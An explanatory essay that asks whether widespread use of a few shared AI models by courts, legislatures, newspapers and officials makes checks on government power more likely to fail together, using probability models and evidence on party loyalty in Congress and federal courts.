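# Does AI make society's checks on power more likely to fail together than they already are?

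## What does it mean for checks on power to fail together, and what is disputed about AI?

Constitutional democracies rely on several checks to restrain the government. A check is a person or body that can stop, expose or punish an abuse of power. A court can annul an order, a legislature can investigate it, a newspaper can publish it, and an official can refuse to carry it out. Having several checks protects people only to the extent that they do not all fail at the same time. In the 2020s, public bodies and newsrooms began using a handful of similar AI systems for advice and drafting, and critics warned that AI would make checks fail together. Skeptics reply that checks staffed by people have always failed together.

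Suppose a finance minister unlawfully orders the tax office to audit everyone who gave money to the opposition. A senior civil servant reads the order first and could refuse to pass it on. A newspaper gets a copy and could print it. A legislative committee could summon the minister, and a court could annul the order once a donor sues. The minister gets away with it only if all four checks fail.

Suppose each check has a failure rate of one in ten, meaning that it fails one time in ten when someone needs it. If the four checks fail independently, the minister gets past all of them about once in ten thousand attempts. Now suppose all four ask the same adviser whether the minister's action is legal and follow the answer, and the adviser is wrong one time in ten. Each check still fails as often as before, but the minister now succeeds one time in ten. Failures are correlated when checks fail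 on the same occasions more often than they would if each failed independently. The adviser here is the common cause, the one factor that makes several checks fail at once. Engineers use the same idea. According to the vocabulary of the IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, common causes make redundancy less effective. For example, a backup pump doesn't help if it shares a power cable with the main pump and that cable fails.

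The same arithmetic applies if a party whip, a rumor or a threat influences the checks instead of an AI adviser. Checks can also fail together without a shared adviser. A cleverly drafted order might fool four careful readers separately, and one check's failure can disable the next, as when the newspaper publishes nothing and the committee never learns that there is anything to ask about.

### The three families of accountability

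Political scientists sort checks by who holds the government to account. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) defines accountability as the actual limits on a government's use of power that come from having to justify its actions and facing possible sanctions. In horizontal accountability, other state institutions hold the executive to account, including courts, legislatures and oversight bodies such as an ombudsman. In vertical accountability, citizens hold the government to account through elections and political parties. In diagonal accountability, the media and civil society do so from outside the formal institutions.

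The three families have different powers. Journalists can reveal misconduct but cannot penalize it, so diagonal accountability ultimately depends on the other two families, as Lührmann and colleagues point out. In the tax case, the newspaper's story matters if a judge, a committee or the voters act on it. Counting checks as interchangeable therefore overstates how many there are. The civil servant fits the scheme awkwardly, as part of the executive that the others restrain, but the civil servant's refusal could end the matter before anyone else hears of it.

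### How several institutions come to use one model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. A company trains it on a large body of writing to predict what comes next, then trains it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to make it helpful and safe. ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic, are assistants built on such models. Training the best models costs so much that few companies do it, and each sells the same model to many customers. A court and a newspaper can share a model without knowing it if the court's legal research software and the newspaper's editing tool both use it. Rival models also resemble one another because their makers use overlapping data and similar methods. When many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones, the situation is usually called monoculture.

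This can reach separate branches through government purchasing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US federal government, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to the executive, the legislature and the judiciary for $1 per agency for up to a year, with continuous updates to newer models. A later agreement with OpenAI, which GSA expected to take effect on October 1, 2026, gives all three branches, as well as state, local and tribal governments, half-price use of ChatGPT models for 27 months. So the office that drafts an order and the bodies that might review it can buy the same model on the same terms.

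The right to buy AI tools does not mean that institutions use them, let alone rely on them. Senate offices have chatbots like ChatGPT but no authorization for more advanced tools, as McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*. Supply can also change abruptly. GSA (2026) removed Anthropic from its purchasing channels on February 27, after President Trump directed agencies to stop using the company's technology. It reversed the removal after a federal court paused the directive on March 26. In this case, a court checked the executive over access to the tool itself. Vendors supply the models and can change them after sale, and their power raises problems beyond honest error.

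### The case that AI raises correlation

In its simplest form, the argument is that people correct one source's error by consulting another source that does not share it. Even a good second source adds little if it is wrong whenever the first one is. AI can do research cheaply and at scale, which may lead readers and officials to rely on fewer providers, and those providers build on a small pool of models with similar training. Newspapers, committees and courts could remain formally separate while getting more and more of their analysis from the same few sources.

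*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) argues that an algorithm may be more accurate than every alternative and still leave legal institutions open to correlated failure once they all adopt it. In the tax case, a shared adviser that erred one time in twenty would halve each check's failure rate from one in ten. But the minister would still succeed one time in twenty, compared with one in ten thousand if the four checks were independent.

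*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft from a Toronto-led group (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues), describes a threat it calls belief homogenization. Homogenization means a fall in the variety of judgments or texts across people or institutions. The draft argues that training narrows the range of ideas a model expresses by rewarding answers that raters find helpful and uncontroversial, and that this narrower range enters public debate when people use the model to summarize issues, find arguments and prepare policy papers. It draws on media research, which finds that news coverage changes few votes directly and has more influence over which issues people notice and what they take the problem to be. The draft does not predict that everyone will adopt one ideology, but agreement could come to reflect what the models have in common more than what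 the evidence supports.

The draft also addresses the hope that competition will push companies toward more varied models. It argues that scientific laboratories have reason to want fresh ideas, while government communications, legal work and compliance reward consistency and low liability. If that is right, market pressure for variety is weakest in many of the offices where checks on power operate.

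Checks on power could also fail together if AI replaces the people a state depends on. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states, economies and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to run. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials have some discretion in interpreting rules. If AI takes over these jobs, the state needs fewer people to cooperate and loses those who might have refused. Oil states are the usual example, because a government funded by oil depends less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them.

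This argument applies even if institutions use different AI models. Ministries and armies might buy from rival companies and still all replace their staff, because they face the same pressures of cost and competition. Kulveit and colleagues use this point to answer the objection that institutions will keep one another in line. They add that institutions can use their influence on one another to do harm as readily as to correct it. For example, a company that no longer depends on workers can spend its profits on lobbying the state. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that in the past, when economic elites captured political institutions, popular movements and the threat of unrest could sometimes restore the balance, but that AI may weaken citizens' economic, ideological, political and military leverage all at once.

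*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025), which is among the gloomiest writing on the subject, argues that AI degrades the press, universities and the rule of law by eroding expertise, short-circuiting decisions and isolating people from one another. This is mainly a claim that AI makes each institution more likely to fail. Every institution could get worse without their failures becoming more closely linked, and the two problems call for different remedies.

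### The human baseline objection

A skeptic can accept most of what critics say about the models and still object to their comparison. Critics often compare AI with four checks that fail independently, which no country has had. In the tax case, the judge may owe the appointment to the minister's party, the committee's chair may need the minister's help at the next election, and the editor may have gone to university with both of them. The people in all four roles follow the same news, much of it from the same official briefings, and remember what happened to the last person who crossed the government. The human baseline is the correlation among checks staffed and advised only by people.

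The skeptic can add that a government set on abusing its power deliberately works on these common causes by appointing loyalists, feeding stories to the press and making examples of those who resist. Even without AI, then, checks may be most likely to fail together when they matter most. If four checks already hold or fail together nearly every time, another shared influence can't make joint failure much more likely. AI might even make it less likely, because a model has no promotion to lose, and a civil servant who consults one may learn that the order is unlawful when no colleague dares to say so.

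Even writers who defend monoculture tend to assume that human judgment varies, which the skeptic denies. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), for example, describes algorithms as replacing "idiosyncratic human judgment". The paper defends monoculture in hiring on the grounds that if every firm ranks applicants with one algorithm, the number of people left without work stays the same, because the number of jobs does. That reasoning does not carry over to checks on power, because no quota fixes how many unlawful orders get stopped, and a single holdout, a check that still works when most others have failed, may be enough to stop one. The paper also covers a hiring case that is closer to this, in which each firm hires everyone above a set score and an applicant has a better chance with varied algorithms than with one. So the skeptic cannot simply borrow the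 defense from hiring, and has to argue that the human judgments AI would replace already vary little.

In the Toronto-led draft, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not address the objection in their section on alternative views. They respond there to the views that societies will adapt unaided and that better-behaved models will be enough. Elsewhere they concede that institutions are already unequal and imperfect, and say that AI can intensify these flaws. This is a claim about degree, so supporting it requires a measurement of the starting point, which the draft does not include.

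They give a better answer when they discuss privacy. When a newspaper prints something false, its rivals can attack it in public. Conversations with an AI system are private, so rivals have nothing to attack even if millions of those conversations share a slant. This would be a difference in kind, but politics based on personal connections is private too, since nobody publishes the assumptions that judges and editors share over dinner. Researchers can at least ask a model the same thousand questions and publish its answers.

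The disempowerment argument addresses the objection more directly. Kulveit and colleagues accept that human institutions have produced seizures of property, the loss of basic rights and genocide. But they argue that those regimes still depended on people, so people kept some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually fell. On this view, human institutions can fail together terribly, but people have a way to recover, which AI might remove. The argument concerns a future in which AI has replaced most officials and soldiers, and applies much less to a court that uses a chatbot to summarize filings.

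### Four separate questions

Whether AI judgments are more correlated than human ones depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent judges, as Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They analyzed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Earlier methods had found that the models agreed far more than their accuracy alone would predict. Once Jo and colleagues allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But this adjustment can also hide correlation. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked uncorrelated because the method treated a question they all got wrong as a hard one. The correlation appeared only as they added more varied models for comparison.

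They note that comparisons with humans require choosing a reference population. For checks on power, that choice could decide the result. A random sample of citizens will probably disagree with one another more than the judges, committee chairs and editors of one capital city do, and AI would be advising the second group or replacing their work.

Correlation between models may not reach institutions. Models could agree almost perfectly and do no harm if officials ignored them or used them only to fix spelling. How large the effect is depends on which offices adopt the same models, which tasks they use them for, and how much a model's errors pass into the judgments of the people who consult it, which is called transmission. Transmission can differ between a judge who forms a view before consulting the model and one who starts with the model's draft.

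One open question is whether the correlation AI causes between checks differs in kind from the correlation that already exists. Two common causes of failure can be equally strong but differ in how easily people notice them, who can manipulate them and whether anyone can undo the damage. A party's hold on a court is visible in its appointments and may loosen after an election. An error in an AI model shared by several checks might go unnoticed for longer, but the vendor could correct it everywhere in an afternoon, or introduce a new one just as quickly. Evidence that AI adds only modestly to the average correlation would not settle this question.

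AI could also make checks less likely to fail together. A newspaper that can't afford lawyers might use a model to test the ministry's account of the law, and a committee might run several models and investigate the cases where they disagree. Hedden and Raghavan find that a single system combining many different algorithms can do at least as well as those algorithms used separately, and often better, but they are unsure whether anyone could build such a system in practice.

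## How much does extra correlation matter when it is already high?

If we put a number on correlation, we can use arithmetic to test the skeptic's argument that the checks have little independence left for AI to remove. The result depends on whether we measure the independence lost or count the abuses that succeed.

Statisticians write the correlation between two checks' failures as ρ (rho). If each check fails with probability p, the chance that both fail at once is p² + ρp(1 − p). This equals p² at ρ = 0, where they fail together only by coincidence, and p at ρ = 1, where neither fails without the other. If a court and a newspaper each fail 10% of the time and the court has failed, the chance that the newspaper fails too is 10% at ρ = 0, 37% at 0.3, 64% at 0.6 and 82% at 0.8. ρ can also be negative, for example if an opposition newspaper works hardest when the courts are friendly to the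 government.

### Counting independent checks

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if jurors are right more often than not and err independently, a majority verdict becomes more reliable as the jury grows, and approaches certainty. The weak assumption is independence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who never influence one another can still err together, because they heard the same lying witness, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot room. Later theorems that drop this assumption no longer conclude that the majority approaches certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. In the correlated model of *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025), a majority's accuracy can level off below 100% however many people vote.

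The effective number of checks expresses this loss in a single figure. It is the number of fully independent checks that would carry as much information as the correlated ones in place. For n checks with the same ρ between every pair, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging n independent judgments divides the random variation by n, and correlation makes that divisor smaller. Five checks are worth 5 independent ones at ρ = 0, about 2.3 at 0.3, 1.5 at 0.6 and 1.2 at 0.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) points out that the result can never exceed 1/ρ, however many checks there are. At ρ = 0.6 the limit is about 1.7, so a country with five such checks could add fifty more of the same kind and gain almost nothing.

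Even a low correlation between judges' errors removes much of the benefit of having several judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI models judged the quality of other models' answers. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.2, which made the ten worth only 3.5 independent judges.

### Five checks and one unlawful order

The effective number describes how much information a group's average judgment contains. But the minister in the tax case succeeds only if every check fails, so the outcome doesn't depend on the average. Working out how often every check fails requires some assumptions.

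Adding an ombudsman to the civil servant, the newspaper, the committee and the court makes five checks. We assume that each check fails on 10% of unlawful orders, that the correlation ρ is the same for every pair, and that one working check is enough to stop an order. We also assume that joint failures follow a beta-binomial model, which *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses for correlated votes among a language model's repeated answers. In this model, each order has a hidden difficulty, which is the chance that any given check fails to stop it, and the five checks fail independently at that rate. When ρ is low, the difficulty of every order is close to 10%, but when ρ is high, most orders are easy for every check to catch and nearly all of them fail on a few.

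Engineers have good evidence that people who don't communicate can still fail together because they find the same things hard. Safety engineers hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently, which would make a majority vote among them very reliable. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested this by asking students at two American universities to write 27 versions of one missile-defense program without discussing it with each other. In a million tests run in 1984, most of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Some students had made the same subtle mistakes in geometry and numerical analysis. Knight and Leveson suggest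 that certain parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. A cleverly drafted order could also be harder for everyone to judge.

In the beta-binomial model, one can follow the failures one at a time. After k checks have failed, the chance that the next one fails is

(p(1 − ρ) + kρ) / ((1 − ρ) + kρ).

At ρ = 0.6, the first check fails 10% of the time. When all the checks before it have failed, the second fails 64% of the time, the third 78%, the fourth 84% and the fifth 87%. The rates rise because each failure is evidence that this is one of the hard occasions, when every check is more likely to fail. Multiplying the five rates gives 3.6%, the share of unlawful orders that get past all five checks.

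| ρ | Effective number of checks | Unlawful orders that all five fail to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.8% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.6% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 6.5% |

Suppose the human baseline correlation is 0.6 and AI raises it to 0.8. These values are illustrative, not measured in any country. The skeptic can point out that most of the protection was gone before AI arrived. Going from 0 to 0.6 makes total failure about 3,600 times as likely, while going from 0.6 to 0.8 less than doubles it. The effective number of independent checks falls by 3.5 in the first step and by 0.3 in the second.

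The critic can instead count the orders that succeed. Of every thousand unlawful orders, 36 succeed at ρ = 0.6 and 65 at 0.8. The rise from 0.6 to 0.8 lets through 29 more, nearly as many as the 36 added by the rise from 0 to 0.6. The ratio for that earlier rise is so large mainly because independent checks almost never all fail. The count is the better guide to harm because people suffer from the orders that succeed, and by that measure more correlation can still do a lot of harm when ρ is already 0.6. The skeptic's argument becomes strong only when ρ is close to 1, because the chance that every check fails is then already near its limit, the 10% failure rate of each check.

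In the same model, adding a sixth check with the same ρ of 0.6 would lower the chance that every check fails only from 3.6% to 3.2%, while adding one that fails independently of the other five would lower it to 0.36%.

These percentages are averages over all unlawful orders and assume that the orders arrive at random. A minister who can recognize the hard occasions, such as the week after a terrorist attack, will save the worst orders for them and succeed more often than the table suggests.

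### Trading accuracy against correlation

The calculations so far assume that AI changes only how often the checks fail together, but it might also make each check less likely to fail. If AI raised ρ from 0.6 to 0.8 but halved each check's failure rate to 5%, all five would fail together about 3.2% of the time, slightly less than the 3.6% in the human case. We therefore couldn't tell whether people had become less safe from a study that found only an increase in correlation.

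The margin is thin, though. To make up for the rise in ρ, AI has to cut each check's failure rate from 10% to about 5.7%, and a smaller improvement leaves people worse off. If human checks started with a ρ of only 0.3 and AI raised it to 0.6, total failure would rise from 0.8% to 1.7% even if AI halved each check's failure rate. So the accuracy defense of AI is stronger if the skeptic is right that human checks are already highly correlated.

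It also relies on ρ staying at 0.8 while the failure rate falls, and better accuracy may itself raise ρ. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had language models read the opening rounds of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and infer which of two conventions each player used for giving hints. They checked how often three copies of a model all misread the same player. On players the models had evidence about, a single copy was wrong 32% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. All three copies were wrong 16% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Opus 5.5. If the errors had been independent, those rates would have been 3.4% and 0.15%.

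Beaumaster and Schrater's explanation is that a stronger model avoids mistakes that a weaker one makes only some of the time, when it is unsure, but keeps the blind spots that every copy has. They found a milder version of the pattern in people who labeled images, judged emotions and forecast world events.

The finding weakens the reassuring argument above, although a card game is very different from a court, and institutions might use different models or add their own knowledge. If AI halved each check's failure rate to 5%, but all the remaining failures came from blind spots common to all five checks, all five would fail together 5% of the time, compared with 3.6% in the human case.

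### The same average can hide different systems

A single ρ also doesn't determine how often all the checks fail together. Banks have the same problem with loans, because a bank can survive a few defaults but not many at once. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) works out every possible pattern of joint defaults for a given default rate and ρ, treating borrowers as interchangeable. The same equations apply to checks. If five checks each fail 10% of the time and ρ is 0.6, the chance that all five fail together can be anywhere from 0% to 6.4%.

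The chance that all five checks fail together could be zero, even when each check sometimes fails and their failures are correlated. Suppose that out of a thousand unlawful orders, each check fails on about a hundred, and every pair of checks has the same ρ. These conditions are met if four checks fail on 107 orders, with the one that holds varying evenly among the five, a single check fails on another 73, and none fails on the rest. At least one check then holds on every order. At the other extreme, the same failure rates and ρ can arise if exactly one check fails on 180 orders and all five fail on 64, leaving people with no protection on those 64.

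Some pairs of real checks are also more correlated than others. Suppose one party controls four of the five checks so completely that they always fail together, while the fifth, a newspaper, is independent of them. Six of the ten pairs then have a ρ of 1 and four have a ρ of 0, so the average is 0.6. The minister gets through only when the party's four checks and the newspaper all fail, which happens 1% of the time. If the newspaper starts using the same AI model as the others and its ρ with each of them rises to 0.5, the average rises to 0.8 and the chance that all five fail rises from 1% to 5.5%.

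Five checks that all consult one common source on 60% of occasions and judge independently on the rest also have an average ρ of 0.6. If they start consulting the source on 80% of occasions, ρ rises to 0.8, but the chance that all five fail together rises by only a third.

| Five checks, each failing 10% of the time | All fail, average ρ = 0.6 | All fail, average ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0% | 2.8% |
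| Four always fail together, and AI links the fifth to them | 1% | 5.5% |
| Beta-binomial model | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| One common source on 60% or 80% of occasions | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Highest possible | 6.4% | 8.2% |

The possible ranges overlap, so a system with a ρ of 0.8 can be safer than one with a ρ of 0.6. The "near doubling" in the worked example therefore comes as much from the beta-binomial model as from correlation. The effect of AI depends mostly on whether it reaches the checks that would otherwise have held out. Making four captured institutions slightly more alike changes almost nothing.

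Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found this gap in real data. Chen gave mathematics problems to 67 language models and fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations between all the pairs. The fitted model predicted that all 67 would be wrong together on 2.3% of the problems, but the actual figure was 5.2%. That figure rests on 17 problems out of 330, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Chen attributes the gap to a shared cause that occasionally makes every language model fail at once and that pairwise correlations cannot capture. Checks on power could have such a cause too. For example, if an order stays secret, a court, a committee and a newspaper will all fail to check it, however well they work otherwise.

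Beaumaster and Schrater prove that if the harm depends on several errors occurring together, error rates for single judgments and for pairs are not enough to decide whether relying on those judgments does more good than harm. For five checks, one would need to count how often all five fail together. Safety analysts at nuclear power plants do something similar when they estimate separately how often two, three or more components in a group fail from a common cause. This is harder in politics because total failures are rare, and an abuse that every check missed may never become public.

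### When shared errors help

Correlation between errors can make failure more or less likely, depending on the task. Beaumaster and Schrater give an example with two beliefs, each wrong 20% of the time. If a task fails only when both beliefs are wrong, it fails 4% of the time when the errors are independent and 20% when the beliefs are always wrong together. If it fails when either belief is wrong, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with shared ones.

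Their theorem generalizes the example. Damage compounds when an extra error does more harm if others have already occurred, as when the last working backup fails. A tendency for errors to occur together then raises the average damage. Damage overlaps when the extra error does less harm, as with a second break in a chain that has already snapped, and the same tendency then lowers the average damage. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) adds that a positive ρ for every pair does not guarantee this with three or more parts, because the theorem needs a stronger kind of dependence. Shared causes usually produce that dependence if each cause makes all the errors more likely or all of them less likely.

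Stopping an abuse is a compounding case, because one working check is enough. Correlation has the opposite effect on wrongful vetoes. If any of the five checks can block a lawful order, correlated mistakes fall on the same orders more often, so fewer orders are blocked overall. Suppose each check wrongly blocks 10% of lawful orders and the beta-binomial model applies again. Five independent checks would stop nearly every abuse, but they would also block 41% of lawful orders, which would make it very hard to govern. The share of lawful orders blocked falls to 18% at ρ = 0.6 and 14% at 0.8.

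Raising the correlation from 0.6 to 0.8 lets through 29 more of every thousand unlawful orders, but it also spares 45 more of every thousand lawful ones from a wrongful veto. If the checks review twenty lawful orders for each unlawful one, about thirty lawful orders are spared for every extra abuse. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A government can usually appeal against a wrongful veto or issue the order again. A successful abuse may be harder to undo, especially if it weakens the checks themselves, as an unlawful audit of opposition donors could. The two kinds of mistake can also have different correlations. For example, a model that accepted official claims too readily would make checks miss the same abuses and do little to reduce wrongful vetoes.

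Many real checks combine both structures. If an order is secret, a court can annul it only after a newspaper has exposed it, so this route fails if either the court or the newspaper does. If each fails 10% of the time independently, the route fails 19% of the time. If their failures are correlated at ρ = 0.6, it fails 13.6% of the time, so correlation helps this route. But a civil servant who might refuse the order is a separate route, and correlation between that official and the other two makes it more likely that both routes fail at once. In Beaumaster and Schrater's experiments with the cooperative card game Hanabi, the two effects roughly canceled out when players had only one life, so that a single misplay ended the game. With two or more lives, the players depended more on covering for one another, and shared errors clearly did harm.

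## Do branches of government check each other when one party or one elite staffs them?

The worked example assumed a correlation of 0.6. Among the shared causes of failure in real checks, political scientists have studied political parties especially closely. A party can fill a presidency, a legislature and much of a judiciary with people who want the same side to win. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, whose constitution relies on the branches of government to restrain one another.

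James Madison, who did much to shape that constitution, expected officials to defend their own branch. In the *Federalist* essays, he argued that each branch needs legal powers to resist the others, and that its members need personal motives for using them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote (quoted in Lowi, 1997, *President v. Congress*). On this view, the committee in the tax case would summon the minister regardless of party, because its members gain standing when the legislature does.

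Parties upset this plan within a few years. Lowi describes how the Federalist party came to control all three branches under the first presidents. Members of Congress later chose presidential candidates in party meetings, so presidents depended on the body they were supposed to balance. But parties have also made the branches more independent of each other. Around 1830, they moved the choice of candidates to national conventions, and presidents gained a popular base of their own.

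### Loyalty to a party instead of a branch

In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that competition between parties had replaced the rivalry between branches that Madison expected. They reasoned that members of Congress care more about their party's success than about the power of Congress (summarized in NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*). In *There is no separation of powers without divided government* (2018), Drutman explains that this is because the president defines the party's image, so members of the president's party lose votes when the president looks bad.

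If that is right, how Congress acts toward the president depends on which party holds the presidency. Under divided government, the opposing party controls at least one chamber, and its members gain by investigating the president. Under unified government, the president's party controls both chambers, and its members lose by investigating, though they have the same legal power to do so.

Judges generally uphold a president's action if Congress authorized it or silently accepted it. For example, the Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that Congress's September 2001 authorization of military force was enough to justify military detentions. A Congress run by the president's party is more likely to authorize or accept what the president does, which leaves judges fewer grounds to object. Levinson and Pildes conclude that strongly independent judicial review "may be possible only when least necessary."

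So party loyalty can keep the courts from checking the president even if no judge cares about party, because the legislature's silence weakens the legal case against the president. The law professor Cass Sunstein praised the article but thought it might overstate its thesis in places. He pointed to Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who tried, without notable success, to protect Congress's powers while a Republican was president.

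### How often Congress investigates its own side

The political scientists Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler identified every congressional investigation of the executive branch from 1898 to 2014, which took up nearly 12,000 days of hearings. Committees spent 44 more days investigating when different parties held the House and the presidency than when one party held both, according to LegBranch's *Who polices the administrative state?* (2018).

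Congress's willingness to investigate a president of its own party has varied a great deal over time. Kriner and Schickler report on Good Authority, a political science site, that Congress routinely investigated alleged misconduct from the late 1930s through the 1970s, even under unified government. Conservative Southern Democrats often sided with Republicans then, and a committee chair could disagree sharply with a president of the same party. For example, the Democratic senator J. William Fulbright investigated Lyndon Johnson's interventions in Vietnam and the Dominican Republic. In the more polarized decades before and since, the president's allies have routinely ignored calls for serious investigations.

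David Mayhew, by contrast, had found that the number of high-publicity investigations in each two-year period from 1946 to 1990 was unrelated to whether government was unified or divided. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because most of Mayhew's period falls in the decades when party mattered least, and a count of high-publicity investigations can miss differences in how long investigations last. Parker and Dull also measured duration, for 1947 to 2004. They found more frequent and longer investigations under divided government in the House, but not in the Senate, according to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014).

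All these studies compare periods that differ in more than party control. *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection* (Lowande and Peck, 2015) offers a sharper test. It examines the effect of the 17th Amendment, which in 1913 gave voters the power to choose US senators, previously held by state legislatures. Voters had always elected the House, so it served as a comparison. Direct election made the Senate substantially more likely to investigate a president of the other party, based on investigations of alleged wrongdoing and gross inefficiency from 1791 to 1926. This supports the claim that members investigate to win votes. But the reform reached the whole Senate at once, while the federal government was growing fast, so other changes may explain part of the rise.

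Party may matter less in oversight that the public never sees. In the study that LegBranch describes, Lowande collected about 50,000 contacts between members of Congress and 16 agencies from 2007 to 2011, a period that includes the change from George W. Bush to Barack Obama. Members had about a 36% chance of contacting an agency during a given Congress, and a typical increase in ideological distance had almost no effect on that chance. If party drove these contacts, Republicans would have pressed hardest on the agencies that moved furthest from them. Lowande suspects that party matters little in private letters because they bring no publicity. Many of the contacts, though, concerned a constituent's problem or a local grant, which is very different from exposing an abuse by an ally.

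A count of hearings calls for the same caution, because it doesn't distinguish critical oversight of the current administration from supportive hearings or investigations of the previous one. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) find that committees oversee their ideological allies under unified government, and they interpret these hearings as constructive and supportive. Committees can also investigate the previous administration, and POGO's *7 ways Congress should sharpen its oversight in 2026* (2026) criticizes Congress for spending much of 2025 on such investigations and on politically charged disputes.

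Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2025 and 2026. In December 2025, Raw Story's *‘Made some lame excuse’* relayed a Washington Post report that senior officials were avoiding requests to testify and that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had held only two full hearings with administration witnesses that year. In MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026), the Associated Press called this Congress a rubber stamp for much of President Trump's agenda.

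### How judges vote

Federal judges generally serve for life and never face voters, so party should influence them less than it influences members of Congress. Whether it does seems to depend on the level of the court. The New York Times analyzed more than 500 court orders from 2025 on Trump's second-term agenda. In the appeals courts, Trump's appointees voted for his administration 133 times and against it 12 times, a rate of 92% in its favor, according to ABA Journal's *Trump’s appellate judge appointees have voted overwhelmingly in his favor* (2026). Other Republican presidents' appointees voted for the administration 68% of the time and Democratic presidents' appointees 27% of the time, according to a summary of the same analysis, *Trump's appeal court judges have backed him 92% of time* (2026).

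Counts that include or focus on the district courts, where most cases start, show much smaller gaps between the parties' appointees. Above the Law's *Rule by Lawsuit* (2025) covers 274 decided cases about executive orders, in which Democratic appointees ruled against the order about 88% of the time and Republican appointees about 77%. In the watchdog group Court Accountability's count of 245 district court orders, reported in The Daily Beast's *New study shows shocking extent of Trump appointees loyalty*, Democratic appointees sided with the administration 39% of the time and Republican appointees 46%. The administration won more often in the second count, but the party gap is about 11 points in the first and 7 in the second.

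A vote for the administration isn't necessarily a failure, since some of its actions were lawful. But if Trump's appointees and Democratic appointees heard similar cases, the 65-point gap between them means their error rates add up to at least 65%.

The lower courts and the Supreme Court may not have heard similar cases. Challengers file in courts they expect to be friendly, and the government's lawyers choose which losses to take to the Supreme Court, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* points out. The justices sided with the administration in 21 of 27 emergency orders between January 2025 and January 2026, but that record is weak evidence of how they would treat a presidential action picked at random.

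Differences in judges' votes can also overstate differences in rulings, because three appeals judges usually decide a case together and a dissenting vote doesn't change the outcome. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler (2026), in *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?*, used all published opinions of the federal appeals courts and found that Trump's appointees cast more conservative votes than other Republican appointees, especially when they sat with Democratic appointees. But panels that included Trump's appointees did not reach more conservative outcomes than panels with other Republican appointees.

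Judges sometimes rule against the president who appointed them. In November 2020 Stephanos Bibas, a Trump appointee, wrote the appeals court opinion that rejected the Trump campaign's attempt to undo the certification of Pennsylvania's vote. In 2025 another Trump appointee, Timothy Reif, joined a unanimous trade court ruling against Trump's tariffs, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Attack on Ex-Federalist Society Chair Risks GOP Support* recounts. Reif is a Democrat on a court that by law must include both parties, so his vote is better evidence of independence from a president than from a party. The Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the tariffs is stronger evidence of independence from a party, because two of Trump's three appointees joined the majority.

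Trump's first term also shows that judges from a president's own party can still rule against him. In challenges to agency policies, his administration won 36% of the time before panels with a Republican majority, according to ABA Journal's *Trump administration wins only 36% of time before GOP-appointed judges*. Four earlier presidents had won 68% to 84% of such cases before judges from their own party. Still, Trump's administration won 17% of the time before all judges, so party made a difference even though it did not decide most cases.

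### How much correlation does party produce?

These voting gaps allow a rough estimate of how much correlation party alone creates. During a single presidency, party loyalty appears as a high failure rate in every check the president's party controls. Over several presidencies, it appears as correlation, because those checks all become lenient when their party wins the White House and strict when it loses.

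Suppose that the two parties hold the presidency equally often and that nothing except party links two judges' votes. Let a be the rate at which judges support a president of their own party, b the rate at which they support one from the other party, and p the average of the two. For two judges of the same party, the correlation between their votes is

((a − b)/2)² / (p(1 − p)).

In the estimates below, *a* comes from Republican appointees' record under Trump and *b* from Democratic appointees' record. This assumes that Democratic appointees would favor a Democratic president just as much.

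| Republican appointees | Their support for Trump's administration | Democratic appointees' support | ρ from party alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's appeals court appointees | 92% | 27% | 0.44 |
| Other Republican presidents' appeals court appointees | 68% | 27% | 0.17 |
| Executive-order cases (Above the Law) | 23% | 12% | 0.02 |
| District court orders (The Daily Beast) | 46% | 39% | 0.005 |

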